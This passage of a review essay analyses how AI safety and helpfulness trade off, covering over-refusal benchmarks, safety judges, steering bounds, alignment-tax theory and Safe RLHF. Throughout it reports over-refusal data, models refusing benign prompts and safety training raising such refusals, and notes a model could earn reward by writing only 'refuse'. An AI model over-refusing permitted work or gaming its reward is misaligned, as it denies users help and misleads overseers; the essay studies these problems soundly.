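Its labels seem sound. *CourtGuard* (2026) argues that judges usually disagree with them because the prompt is ambiguous or the judge is over-cautious. Scoring partial refusals is a bigger difficulty. Wu and colleagues count only full compliance, so a partial refusal lowers the score. Another study might count only outright refusals as over-refusals. In that case, 90% compliance in the first study would not be equivalent to 10% over-refusal in the second, because only the first study counts partial refusals against the model.

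XSB, a newer test from *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025), has 580 prompts, distinguishes full from partial refusals and extends XSTest's ten prompt types to twelve. Language models drafted the prompts, and people filtered and corrected them. XSB can give very different results from XSTest. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on their own trained version of Qwen3-8B and on a rival method, MTSA. Their model refused fewer safe prompts than MTSA on XSTest (26.4% against 38.4%) but slightly more on XSB (56.8% against 53.5%). The XSB gap is within the margin of error, so the claim that their model over-refuses less holds only on XSTest.

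OR-Bench is a larger collection of safe prompts that models tend to refuse, with a further 600 toxic prompts as a control. It was built using an automatic filter to keep harmful prompts out of the safe part. *DDOR* (2026), which proposes a competing way to generate safe prompts that models refuse, tested that filter on 150 supposedly safe prompts from OR-Bench's hard set and 150 from its toxic set. The filter passed 28.28% of the harmful prompts as safe. The paper's error rates are consistent only if its labels count 198 of the 300 prompts as harmful, which means that at least 48 of the 150 hard-set prompts are harmful by those labels. If the labels are right, OR-Bench penalizes models for correctly refusing those prompts and makes more permissive models look better than they should.

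### General ability

The ability column in the PolicyAlign table is the easiest to score because every question has a known answer, and the score is usually the percentage of correct answers. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions with ten options across many subjects. GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and MATH500 has 500 competition math problems.

A test can only detect a loss of ability if the model had some to begin with. GPQA offers four options, so guessing gets 25%. Every version of LLaMA-3.2-3B in the table scored below that, between 21.7% and 24.2%, so a third of its ability average is close to pure noise. Testing Qwen2.5-7B on GPQA alone would have missed the damage from supervised fine-tuning. Its GPQA score rose from 26.26 to 27.78, while its score fell from 53.4 to 40.4 on MATH500 and from 51.70 to 45.95 on MMLU-Pro.

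The format of the test questions also matters. Ma and colleagues used six other ability tests and gave them to the model as plain text to complete, without the formatting of a conversation between a user and an assistant. With every safety method, the model scored close to its original. This is weak evidence that safety training doesn't reduce ability, because the plain-text format bypasses much of what safety training changes. The researchers also tested their safety prompt on a model without safety training, and its ability scores matched the original's to two decimal places because the test inputs left out the prompt.

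Mathematics problems give a model no reason to refuse, so putting the policy in the prompt could produce the highest ability score even though the model refused nearly a third of XSTest's safe prompts.

### Composite scores and retuned baselines

ShallowDefend defends against attackers who spread a harmful request over several turns. At each turn, the model writes a short assessment of what the user wants, commits to a decision such as "comply" or "refuse", and then replies. Reinforcement learning rewards only the final turn. In the self-verified version, a rule checks the decision against the known nature of the conversation. In the external version, a separate classifier judges the reply.

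Since ability hardly differed between methods, Ma and colleagues plotted safety against a composite helpfulness score instead:

$$\text{helpfulness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(100 - \text{XSTest refusal rate}) + 10 \times \text{MT-Bench}\big]$$

MT-Bench consists of ordinary conversations that a language model rates from 1 to 10 for quality. Multiplying the rating by ten puts it on roughly the same scale as a percentage, so one MT-Bench point counts as much as ten percentage points on XSTest, or 25 of its 250 safe prompts.

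That weighting decides some of the comparisons. On Qwen3-8B, the self-verified model answered 73.6% of the XSTest prompts and scored 7.36 on MT-Bench, for a composite of 73.6. MUSE-D, which was trained with DPO, answered 79.6% but scored only 5.87 on MT-Bench, for a composite of 69.15. The self-verified model is also safer, so it beats MUSE-D on both axes of the plot. If XSTest were the only measure of helpfulness, MUSE-D would be more helpful but less safe. If XSB replaced XSTest in the formula, MUSE-D would lead by 58.9 to 58.4. Even the original lead of 4.45 points is within the margin of error, which is nearly five points if the errors on the two tests are independent.

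One half of the composite can also improve while the other gets worse. Training Qwen3-8B with the self-verified reward raised its MT-Bench score from 6.08 to 7.36, but its XSTest refusals rose from 7.2% to 26.4%. Nearly all of the MT-Bench gain came from the safety prompt, which raised the untrained model's score to 7.33. Averaging the two results hides most of the increase in refusals. Publishing both numbers is better because it lets readers choose the weights.

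Ma and colleagues were careful about their baselines, and this changed their results considerably. They first trained the rival methods on Qwen3-8B with the published settings. For four of them, DPO, MUSE-D, MTSA and X-Boundary, the result was indistinguishable from the original model, so they looked for the cause in each case:

- DPO's learning rate was too low for this model, so they raised it and trained for eight epochs.
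- Only 32% of the preferred answers in MUSE-D's mixed data were refusals. They switched to another part of its data, where the figure was 89%.
- They had rescaled MTSA's training target themselves, which made it far too easy to reach, and they restored the original scale.
- X-Boundary, which alters the model's internal representations, needed an extra data set and a rebalanced training objective.

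The original Qwen3-8B had an average safety score of 46.1. After retuning, X-Boundary scored 64.6, DPO 80.2, MTSA 84.8 and MUSE-D 85.7. The self-verified model scored 93.4, 7.7 points above the best rival. Compared with the rivals' failed versions, its lead would have been more than 40 points. The retuned rivals also refused many more safe prompts than the original model, so retuning changed both their safety and their helpfulness.

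The baselines on Llama-3.1-8B used their published settings. DPO gained 9.5 points on that model, compared with 34 on Qwen3-8B after retuning. Similar retuning might have improved the Llama baselines too.

### The same model under six judges

Ma and colleagues used OpenAI's gpt-5-mini as their main safety judge and repeated the safety tests with five other judges. The table below gives the percentage of conversations each judge rated safe. The first two columns show results for the original Qwen3-8B on two sets of multi-turn attacks, one built from AdvBench and the other called CoSafe. The third shows results for Llama-3.1-8B with X-Boundary on the AdvBench attacks.

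| Judge | Qwen3-8B, AdvBench | Qwen3-8B, CoSafe | X-Boundary, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 49.2 | 82.6 | 97.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 62.0 | 60.9 | 97.7 |
| StrongREJECT | 77.1 | 31.5 | 99.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 83.7 | 97.3 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | 42.4 | 93.1 | 36.8 |
| HarmBench-13B | 52.7 | 71.8 | 95.2 |

The judges' relative strictness varies with the test and the method, so changing the judge can change the ranking rather than shift every score equally. StrongREJECT is among the most lenient judges on the AdvBench attacks and by far the strictest on CoSafe. X-Boundary nearly solves the AdvBench attacks according to four judges, but Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard give it the lowest safety score of any method tested on those attacks. One possible explanation is that X-Boundary makes the model produce garbled text instead of refusals, and judges score such text differently, but the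 paper doesn't examine this.

On Qwen3-8B, the self-verified model ranked first or second in all 25 combinations of the five extra judges and five test sets, while the external version fell outside the top two in nine. The paper describes all five extra judges as held out from training, but one of them, HarmBench-13B, supplied the external version's reward. On the AdvBench attacks, the external version leads MUSE-D by 3.7 points according to HarmBench-13B but trails it by 4.7 according to Qwen3Guard. The 2022 red-teaming scores were circular in the same way.

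High agreement with human labels can make a judge look more reliable than it is. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges with human labels on two sets of answers. StrongREJECT agreed with the labels on 89.5% of answers in the first set and 93.0% in the second. The best judge, JADES, which splits each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each, agreed on 92.3% and 95.2%. But only 73 of the 330 attacks in the second set had succeeded, so a judge that always answered "failed" would have been right 78% of the time. JailbreakBench's judge was right 85.5% of the time, yet more than a third of the attacks it flagged as successful had failed.

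*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results for automated judges. It collected human ratings for 6,642 answers that a version of StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, and people considered only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for the harmful and harmless groups, so the figure here comes from its counts.) Four other judges did only slightly better than chance on a balanced sample of these answers.

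The study's sample explains much of its disagreement with Mu. One judge had already flagged every answer in it, so the easy refusals were missing. Some attacks also tried up to 10,000 variations of a request, enough to find answers that fool a judge even if the model never gives real help. The study therefore shows how judges fail under heavy attack, and its 22% figure does not apply to ordinary test answers. Mu's figures are a better guide to less selected answers, though they come from a single-author preprint and fairly small data sets.

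False alarms distort the measured harm rate most when real harm is rare. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are harmful, and a judge catches them all but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. The measured harm rate is then about 6%, and about five out of six flagged answers are mistakes. A method could lower the measured rate just by changing the style of its refusals. The harm scores in the PolicyAlign table come from Qwen3Guard alone, so the gap between 4.73 and 5.61 is too small to rank two methods with any confidence.

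The accuracy of model judges also varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that they are better at spotting explicit violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A test made up mostly of violent requests may therefore overstate how well its judge would do on financial ones.

Judges of helpfulness have similar problems. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) built a benchmark for reward models from GPT-4's ratings, which matched human preferences on 75.4% of helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of harmlessness pairs. Among the ten best reward models, the rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of −0.57, which the researchers took as a sign that judging one well makes it harder to judge the other.

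That conclusion is doubtful because selecting the top ten models by total score itself pushes the correlation down: a model that is weak on one goal gets in only if it is strong on the other. Across all 19 models in the published table, the correlation between the two goals is about +0.67 when the two scores for each goal are averaged. Models that do well on one goal generally do well on the other, but the best judge of helpfulness may still be a poor choice for judging harm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first on helpfulness but was well behind GPT-4o on harmlessness.

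### Instructions that build in the trade-off

A judge's instructions can create or remove a trade-off. In a hypothetical test, half of the requests are harmful. A cautious model refuses all of these and gives benign requests answers worth 7 out of 10, while a permissive model gives every request an answer worth 9. If the judge rates only how well each answer does the task, refusals score 0, so the cautious model averages 3.5 and the permissive one 9. If the helpfulness instructions also reward safety, so that a polite refusal of a harmful request scores 8 and a harmful answer scores 1, the cautious model averages 7.5 and the permissive one 5. The cautious model then leads on both safety and measured helpfulness, so the trade-off disappears even though neither model has changed.

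Telling a judge to put harmlessness first when comparing two answers has a similar effect. The safer answer wins whenever the judge sees a difference in safety, and helpfulness only breaks ties, so a high win rate mostly measures safety. Both designs appear in the training experiments described later.

The opposite mistake is to score every refusal as a success, even when the request is benign. Ma and colleagues avoided this by training on an equal mix of harmful and benign conversations and rewarding the model for complying with the benign ones. They also had to require a reply after the decision, because the model could otherwise have earned its reward on harmful conversations by writing only "refuse".

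The cleanest design scores harm only on harmful requests and helpfulness only on benign ones, and the judges' instructions for each score don't mention the other goal. Dual-use requests don't fit this division, so their answers need both scores, which the study should report separately before combining them.

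## What theory says about whether the trade-off is unavoidable

If a model could tell harmful requests from benign ones perfectly, it could refuse all of the harmful ones without being less helpful to honest users. But a model can't sort dual-use requests by their text alone. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise, which could come from a vaccine researcher or from someone trying to make a virus that evades the immune system.

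Suppose 1,000 honest users and 100 malicious ones each send one request. 950 of the honest requests are plainly benign, 80 of the malicious ones are plainly harmful, and the other 50 honest and 20 malicious requests have exactly the same wording. A model that answers this shared wording is safe on 80% of malicious requests and useful on 100% of honest ones. A model that refuses it is safe on 100% and useful on 95%. Refusing it at random some of the time gives results on the straight line between these two points. No refusal rule based only on the text can do better, so the trade-off in this example is unavoidable, though fairly small.

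Information from outside the text changes this. Wybitul proposes that users verify their identity or professional certification before they get answers in sensitive categories. If 40 of the 50 honest senders had the right credentials and no malicious ones did, the model could refuse everyone else and score 100% on harmlessness and 99% on helpfulness. The proposal is untested. It would link people's identities to their questions and could exclude researchers in countries without the required certificates. But it might not inconvenience many people, since Wybitul estimates that demanding verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries.

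The example also assumes that a model must either answer in full or refuse. In a controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues compared a model trained to refuse or comply with one trained to give as much help as safety allowed. The second model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on other prompts, and its safe answers were more helpful. Partial answers can therefore achieve a better trade-off than choosing between full answers and refusals.

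### Judging requests better or just refusing more

When the wording does differ, the size of the trade-off depends on how well the model tells requests apart. Signal detection theory separates this skill from a general readiness to refuse. If a model refuses a share $H$ of unsafe requests and a share $F$ of safe ones, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)],$$

where $z(p)$ is the point on a standard normal curve with a share $p$ of the area below it. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a lower $c$ means more refusals of every kind. Changing $c$ alone trades one error for the other, while raising $d'$ can reduce both.

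*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) measured $d'$ and $c$ in 13 models under eight kinds of system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Every model refused more readily when the prompt stressed refusing (average $c$ of 0.30) than when it stressed answering (average $c$ of 0.55). More detailed prompts also increased refusals, but $d'$ stayed at about 2.4. At that $d'$, lowering $c$ from 0.55 to 0.30 raises refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and of safe ones from 4% to 7%.

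The evidence comes mainly from ten open-weight models, because the three frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each. The labels are also rough, since a human rater agreed with the automated judging on 69% of 105 answers.

Differences between models are much larger. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful compliance across 21 models. Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of benign requests and complied with 0.3% of harmful ones, while Airavata refused 40.7% and complied with 11.7%. If every answer that did not comply is counted as a refusal, their $d'$ values are about 4.0 and 1.4. Llama-3-8B does better than Airavata on both measures, but it still has its own trade-off curve, and moving along that curve to comply with fewer harmful requests would mean refusing more benign ones.

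Safety training can make models worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split the refusals in training data into a stock statement of refusal and an explanation of why the request is harmful. Training on the stock statements made models rely on superficial cues, whereas training on the explanations alone reduced false refusals at a similar level of safety. Some of the trade-off in older experiments was therefore avoidable.

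### Bounds on steering

Changing a model's activations to make it safer could reduce its general ability even if the model sorted every request correctly. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) derives bounds for steering vectors. It measures alignment as a score $B$ from −1 to 1, equal to the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one. It measures helpfulness as the probability $P$ of a correct answer to a question unrelated to the behaviour being steered. $B_0$ and $P_0$ are the values before steering, and $r$ is the strength of the steering vector.

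The theory assumes that:

- the change in the model's final layer is proportional to $r$, with a constant $\lambda$;
- this change favours every aligned answer over every misaligned one by at least a margin $\Delta$ per unit of change;
- on unrelated questions, it pushes the likely answers up or down at random, with standard deviation $\sigma$ and no preference for the correct one.

The published lower bound on alignment and upper bound on correct answers are

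$$B(r) \ge \tanh(\Delta\lambda r + \operatorname{arctanh} B_0),$$

$$P(r) \le \frac{P_0}{P_0 + (1-P_0)\,\alpha(1-\varepsilon)\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\lambda\sigma\beta)^2 r^2\right)}.$$

The function $\tanh$ is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. The number $\varepsilon$ is the probability of the unlikely answers that the proof leaves out. The constants $\beta$ and $\alpha$ depend on the question. $\beta$ reflects the size of the random pushes, and $\alpha$ reflects how evenly the wrong answers split between those pushed up and down.

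The theorem's alignment bound mistakenly has $\Delta\lambda$ where the proof in the paper's appendix gives $\Delta\lambda/2$. The proof also limits $\alpha$ to at most 0.5, although setting it to 1 is a convenient idealisation. The table shows the effect of both differences for $B_0 = -0.5$, $\Delta\lambda = 1$, $P_0 = 0.9$, $\lambda\sigma\beta = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0$.

| Strength $r$ | Minimum alignment, as published | Minimum alignment, from the proof | Maximum correct, $\alpha = 1$ | Maximum correct, $\alpha = 0.5$ |
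|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.42 | −0.05 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

The version from the proof can be checked with odds. A starting alignment of −0.5 means the odds of an aligned answer are 1 to 3. Steering multiplies these odds by at least $e^{\Delta\lambda r}$, so with $\Delta\lambda = 1$ and $r = 1$ the bound gives odds of 2.72 to 3, which is an alignment just below zero.

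A small example shows why the loss of correct answers is quadratic. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 90% and two wrong answers have 5% each. Steering raises the score of one wrong answer by $x$ relative to the correct answer and lowers the other by $x$. Their combined weight changes from 0.1 to

$$0.05\,(e^{x} + e^{-x}) \approx 0.1\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x^2\right).$$

The answer that moves up gains more than the other loses, so the correct answer loses probability. With $x = 0.5r$, this gives the upper bounds in the $\alpha = 1$ column of the table. At $r = 4$, the exact probability is 0.71 and the bound is 0.75.

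Each row of the table gives a minimum for alignment and a maximum for accuracy, not predictions, so a steered model may be more aligned or less accurate than the numbers shown. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the maximum accuracy doesn't drop below the model's original 90% until $r$ is about 2.8, so the theorem doesn't prove any loss for weaker steering. The bound also doesn't always hold. Its probability of holding is 80% if the proof covers the ten most likely answers.

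Wolf and colleagues conclude that mild steering is efficient because alignment rises linearly with steering strength $r$, while helpfulness falls only quadratically. But their theory bounds the probability of correct answers only from above, so the loss of helpfulness could be much larger. The case for mild steering therefore depends on their experiments.

### What the steering experiments found

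The researchers steered Llama 2 13B, a model without safety training, away from harmful and racist answers, and steered its safety-trained chat version towards them. They measured behaviour on 100 harmful instructions and 100 racist statements. They measured helpfulness with MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, using 100 questions from each of several subjects such as international law and medical genetics.

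A strength of 2.5 was enough to reverse the average behaviour in every case, and the researchers judged the loss on MMLU at that strength acceptable. The probability of a correct answer was highest near $r = 0$ and fell roughly as a parabola on either side. The chat model's scores on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, followed the same pattern. Steering towards harm also reduced ability, so the loss seems to come from disturbing the model rather than from harmlessness itself.

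The fitted constants agree less well with direct measurements. Fitting the helpfulness curve gave $\lambda\sigma\beta$ between 0.33 and 0.66, while direct measurements of the random pushes gave 0.1 to 0.4. For $\Delta\lambda$, the fits gave 0.5 to 3 and the direct measurements 0.1 to 0.4. If the fits used the published formula, correcting it doubles the fitted values and widens the gap. Wolf and colleagues attribute the mismatch to measuring $\Delta$ across the whole range of strengths, when most of the change in behaviour happens in a small part of it.

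The smooth curve for harmful instructions also only weakly supports the $\tanh$ formula. The model always produced its most probable words, so its response to each instruction switched abruptly at some strength. Averaging over 100 instructions with different switching points produced the gradual rise.

Later work suggests that how much helpfulness a model loses depends on how developers build the steering vector. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) traces the loss to changes in which parts of the text the model attends to, and adjusts the vector to avoid those changes. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ordinary steering at high strength reduced average utility almost to zero for two of the four behaviours tested. The adjusted vectors kept utility fairly stable at every strength, with only a slightly weaker steering effect. These vectors break the assumption that pushes are random, so the quadratic loss need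 not apply to them.

*Why Steering Works* (2026) offers another explanation, that utility falls because steering moves activations out of the region where the model normally operates. Under this explanation, leaving that region also weakens the steering effect, so very strong steering may stop improving behaviour. The alignment bound, by contrast, approaches 1 as $r$ grows, but it assumes that the final layer changes in proportion to $r$, which holds only for moderate strengths. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) accordingly recommends looking for a good strength only below the point where the output degenerates, for example by no longer depending on the prompt.

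### The alignment tax as an angle

*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) gives a more general theory that covers training as well as steering. It treats safety as a direction $v^*$ in the space of a model's activations, and each capability as the direction in which small changes improve that capability fastest. A safety method shifts the activations by a vector $\delta$ of length at most $B$ (unrelated to the alignment score above). The safety gain $\Delta_S$ is the component of $\delta$ along $v^*$, and the capability change $\Delta_C$ is the component along the capability's direction.

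Young defines the alignment tax rate $\tau$ as the squared length of the projection of $v^*$ onto the capability subspace, which is the space that all the capability directions span. With a single capability at an angle $\theta$ to safety, $\tau = \cos^2\theta$. The most safety available for a given change in capability is then

$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C\cos\theta + \sin\theta\,\sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}.$$

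With a budget of 1, the formula gives these results:

| Angle | Tax rate $\tau$ | Most safety with capability unchanged | Capability change at maximum safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.75 | 0.50 | +0.87 |
| 90° | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 100° | 0.03 | 0.98 | −0.17 |
| 150° | 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.87 |

At 30°, maximising safety also improves the capability. Young nevertheless describes an angle near zero as the hardest case, in which any gain in safety loses nearly as much capability. The formula gives the opposite result, because at zero degrees it reduces to $\Delta_S = \Delta_C$ and the two rise together. Safety and capability conflict only when the angle is above 90°, and the conflict is complete at 180°. The tax rate $\tau$ is the same at 30° and 150° because it squares the projection. It still determines how much safety can be gained without changing the capability at all, which is $B\sqrt{1-\tau}$.

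The theory also predicts that part of the tax shrinks as models get larger. This part comes from overlap between safety and capabilities that occurs only because a model has to fit many unrelated features into a limited space. If those features point in random directions, $m'$ unrelated capabilities in a model with $d$-dimensional activations add about $m'/d$ to the tax rate. For 40 capabilities and 4,096 dimensions, that is about 1%. The rest of the overlap comes from the tasks themselves and does not shrink. Young suggests the example of persuasive writing, a skill that is dual-use in the way some requests are, because persuading and manipulating people both require understanding what they believe.

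Young treats harmlessness and helpfulness as two alignment goals that may conflict, and claims that holding a capability fixed can improve the trade-off between them. But this constraint can't improve the results that training can reach, because any shift it allows was also allowed without it. The apparent improvement comes from dividing each gain by the largest gain still possible under the constraint. For two perpendicular goals whose projections on the capability are 0.5 and −0.5, the constraint raises the largest equal gain from 0.71 to 0.82 in the rescaled units, but without rescaling the gain stays at 0.71 of the budget.

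The paper contains no experiments. It shows that several earlier findings fit the theory, such as small losses from low-rank safety training and larger losses in reasoning than in other abilities. Young does not count these findings as evidence for the theory, because any theory that allows a smooth range from full conflict to independence would fit them too.

### How the two theories differ

Wolf and colleagues use "helpfulness" to mean answering unrelated questions correctly, which Young would call a capability. Neither paper works out the effect on over-refusal, which benchmarks such as MMLU don't measure. Young's framework could treat answering benign requests as a capability, but someone would first have to find the direction that corresponds to it.

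Both theories assume linearity, but of different things. Young assumes that safety and capability change in proportion to the shift, so a shift in a safety direction perpendicular to a capability does not reduce that capability. Wolf and colleagues assume linearity only in the final layer's response and in the separation of aligned from misaligned answers. They also treat their steering vector as perpendicular to the answers on unrelated questions, yet they derive a loss that grows with $r^2$. The results are compatible for small shifts, where a term in $r^2$ is negligible. For larger shifts, Young's prediction of no loss is too optimistic, and Young acknowledges that the theory describes only models close to the original.

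Experiments can refute the assumptions behind each theory, but fitting a curve with free constants is a poor test of them. The alignment bound would not apply to a steering vector that raised the probability of some misaligned answers more than that of aligned ones, though Wolf and colleagues also prove a weaker version that holds despite a few such answers. The helpfulness bound would fail if steering systematically favoured the correct answers to unrelated questions.

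Researchers could test Young's theory by measuring the angle between safety and each capability before safety training, then checking afterward whether the capabilities predicted to lose the most did. If the losses were unrelated to the angles, the theory would be of little use for planning. The test would need the angle itself, because the tax rate can be the same for a predicted loss and a predicted gain.

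### Whether safety has directions of its own

Several training methods try to avoid the trade-off by keeping safety updates away from directions that matter for general ability. For example, *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) projects the safety updates so that, to a first approximation, they leave general ability unchanged.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, challenge the related idea that safety has its own directions, which developers could isolate or protect. For each of five Llama and Qwen models, they subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned version's and took the directions of greatest change as a candidate "safety subspace". They built a second candidate by training the base model only on safe answers from BeaverTails. They then trained the aligned and safety-tuned models further on mathematics problems,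 harmful answers or a mixture of both, and kept or removed the part of each update that lay in the candidate subspace.

Updates restricted to the candidate directions generally taught the model more mathematics, and also more harmful behaviour, than updates restricted to the same number of random directions. Training Qwen-2.5 3B on a mixture with 20% harmful data raised its accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 61% to 73%, and its harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99 on a scale of 1 to 5. Filtering this update did not remove harm selectively. When the filter let half of the directions through, the scores were 65% and 1.69. A filter built from random directions gave 64% and 1.57, so the candidate subspace offered no advantage.

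In the aligned models, the main directions of the updates from mathematics training and harmful training overlapped most with each other. This is equally hard to reconcile with the idea that alignment and harmful training push the same safety directions in opposite ways. If they did, their updates should have overlapped most.

These results are good evidence against using the largest weight changes as a safety filter. A safety direction may still exist, because a direction can matter a lot for safety without being among the largest changes. Training a base model on safe answers also teaches it to answer questions in the first place, which could explain some of the overlap with mathematics training.

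The test of activations is less convincing. Mathematics problems and harmful prompts activated overlapping subspaces, and two sets of harmful prompts didn't always overlap more with each other than with mathematics. But two groups of activations can share a subspace and still be separable, just as two groups of points on a plane can lie on opposite sides of a line. Mathematics problems are easy to tell from harmful requests, so overlap between their subspaces can't show that a model fails to distinguish them.

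The dispute is also narrower than it seems, because a method that protects mathematics only has to avoid the directions the model uses for mathematics and doesn't need a subspace devoted to safety. NSPO, one of the methods in the PolicyAlign comparison, restricts training in this way. According to Young, its developers reported losses below 1% on most tests of ability, with exceptions in mathematics and coding. In the PolicyAlign results for LLaMA-3.2-3B, NSPO barely reduced general ability but did not prevent over-refusal, and the model fully answered 21 fewer of XSTest's 250 safe prompts than the original model did.

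## Training for both goals at once

A developer who wants a model to be both harmless and helpful can set a limit on harm and maximise helpfulness within it, give each goal a weight, or train for each goal separately and combine the results. Papers that introduce such methods usually report a better trade-off than competing methods. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, which does not introduce a method, found that its training runs moved models along roughly the same trade-off line between safety and helpfulness.

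### A limit on harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, built their method around a limit on harm. It has three steps:

1. Crowdworkers label answers as safe or unsafe and rank pairs separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, as in BeaverTails.
2. The researchers train two models on these judgements. A reward model gives each answer a helpfulness score $R$, and a cost model gives it a harm score $C$. The safety labels fix the zero point of $C$, so unsafe answers should score above zero and safe ones below it.
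3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant to maximise its average $R$ while keeping its average $C$ within the limit.

In symbols, training solves

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the assistant's weights and $d$ sets how strict the limit is. With $d = 3$, the average cost has to be −3 or lower.

To enforce the limit, the method uses the kind of adjustable penalty described earlier. Its size $\lambda$ is called a Lagrange multiplier:

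$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \big[-\mathbb{E}[R] + \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C] + d)\big].$$

Training alternates between improving the assistant at the current $\lambda$ and updating $\lambda$ by the rule

$$\ln \lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln \lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C] + d).$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.04, its value in the later rounds of training. Then $\lambda$ rises to 1.08 if the average cost is 2 above the limit and falls to 0.92 if it is 2 below. Harm makes up $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ of the combined training signal, which is half when $\lambda$ is 1 and four fifths when $\lambda$ is 4.

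The limit applies to the average cost of the answers. If nine answers each have a cost of −4 and one has a cost of +6, the average is −3, so the assistant satisfies the limit even though one answer in ten is harmful. Dai and colleagues would have preferred a limit on every answer, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that.

The starting model, Alpaca-7B, gave harmful answers to 53.08% of the test prompts. After three rounds of Safe RLHF, the figure fell to 2.45%, as judged by crowdworkers. Between rounds, the researchers attacked the latest model themselves to find new training prompts, and after the first round they tightened the limit from 0 to −3. Human judges gave the final model an Elo lead over Alpaca-7B of 364 points on helpfulness and 238 on harmlessness, which corresponds to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons.

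The researchers also trained models with a fixed penalty on harm, trying seven weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness too much, and weights of 5 or more favoured harmlessness too much. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but GPT-4, which judged the comparison, still rated those models below the ones trained with Safe RLHF.

It is unclear why a weight that changes during training should do better, since if $\lambda$ settles at some value, a fixed weight of that size has the same best solution. The advantage could come from applying a heavy penalty while the model is still harmful and a lighter one later, or from gaps in the sweep, which tested no fixed weights between 2 and 5. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

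The separate labels for helpfulness and safety may have been the more useful part of the work. Crowdworkers agreed with one another on 69.0% of helpfulness rankings and 66.5% of safety rankings, but on only 61.7% of single overall preferences. Ordinary RLHF on the overall preferences notably improved helpfulness, but it improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did.

### Sweeping a weight

DPO can train on two goals by adding their losses with a weight on each. The difficulty is that a training step that improves the weighted sum can make the less important goal worse. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, try to prevent this with a method called RACO, which corrects each step before taking it:

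1. For a batch of preference pairs, compute $g_1$ and $g_2$, the directions of weight change that improve each goal fastest.
2. Combine them with the developer's chosen weights: $g_0 = w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2$. Ordinary loss weighting moves the model along $g_0$.
3. Find a mixture of $g_1$ and $g_2$ which, when added to $g_0$, gives the worse-off goal the largest possible gain. The correction's length can't exceed a set fraction $c$ of the length of $g_0$.
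4. Cap each goal's coefficient in the mixture at that goal's own weight, rescale the correction to its allowed length, and take the corrected step.

For example, let $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-0.6, 0.8)$, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Then $g_0 = (0.68, 0.16)$. For a small step, each goal's gain is proportional to the dot product of the step with that goal's direction, so the first goal gains 0.68 and the second loses 0.28. With $c = 0.5$, the best correction points entirely along $g_2$ and changes the step to about (0.47, 0.44). The first goal now gains 0.47 and the second gains 0.07.

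The cap has no effect in this example, because rescaling cancels it when the correction contains only one goal. If the correction were 30% goal 1 and 70% goal 2, the cap would reduce goal 2's coefficient to 0.2 and leave goal 1's at 0.3. After rescaling, goal 2's share would be 40% instead of 70%. The researchers found that without the cap, the corrections tended to favour the less important goal too much.

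Chen and colleagues prove that if RACO's training converges, it does so at a point where, to a first approximation, no small step can improve the weighted sum of the losses. Ordinary loss weighting with the same weights targets the same kind of point, so RACO doesn't optimise a better goal. Any advantage has to come from reaching a different one of these points, from making more progress in a limited training run, or from differences between the training loss and the test scores.

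For the safety experiments, the researchers trained base and instruction-tuned versions of two four-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, on preference pairs for the BeaverTails questions. They set the weight on helpfulness to 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8, and compared RACO with ordinary loss weighting and with AMoPO, another method that needs no reward model. One judge model scored the answers for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. RACO's plotted fronts were generally better, but at high weights on harmlessness it was slightly less harmless than some rivals, though much more helpful.

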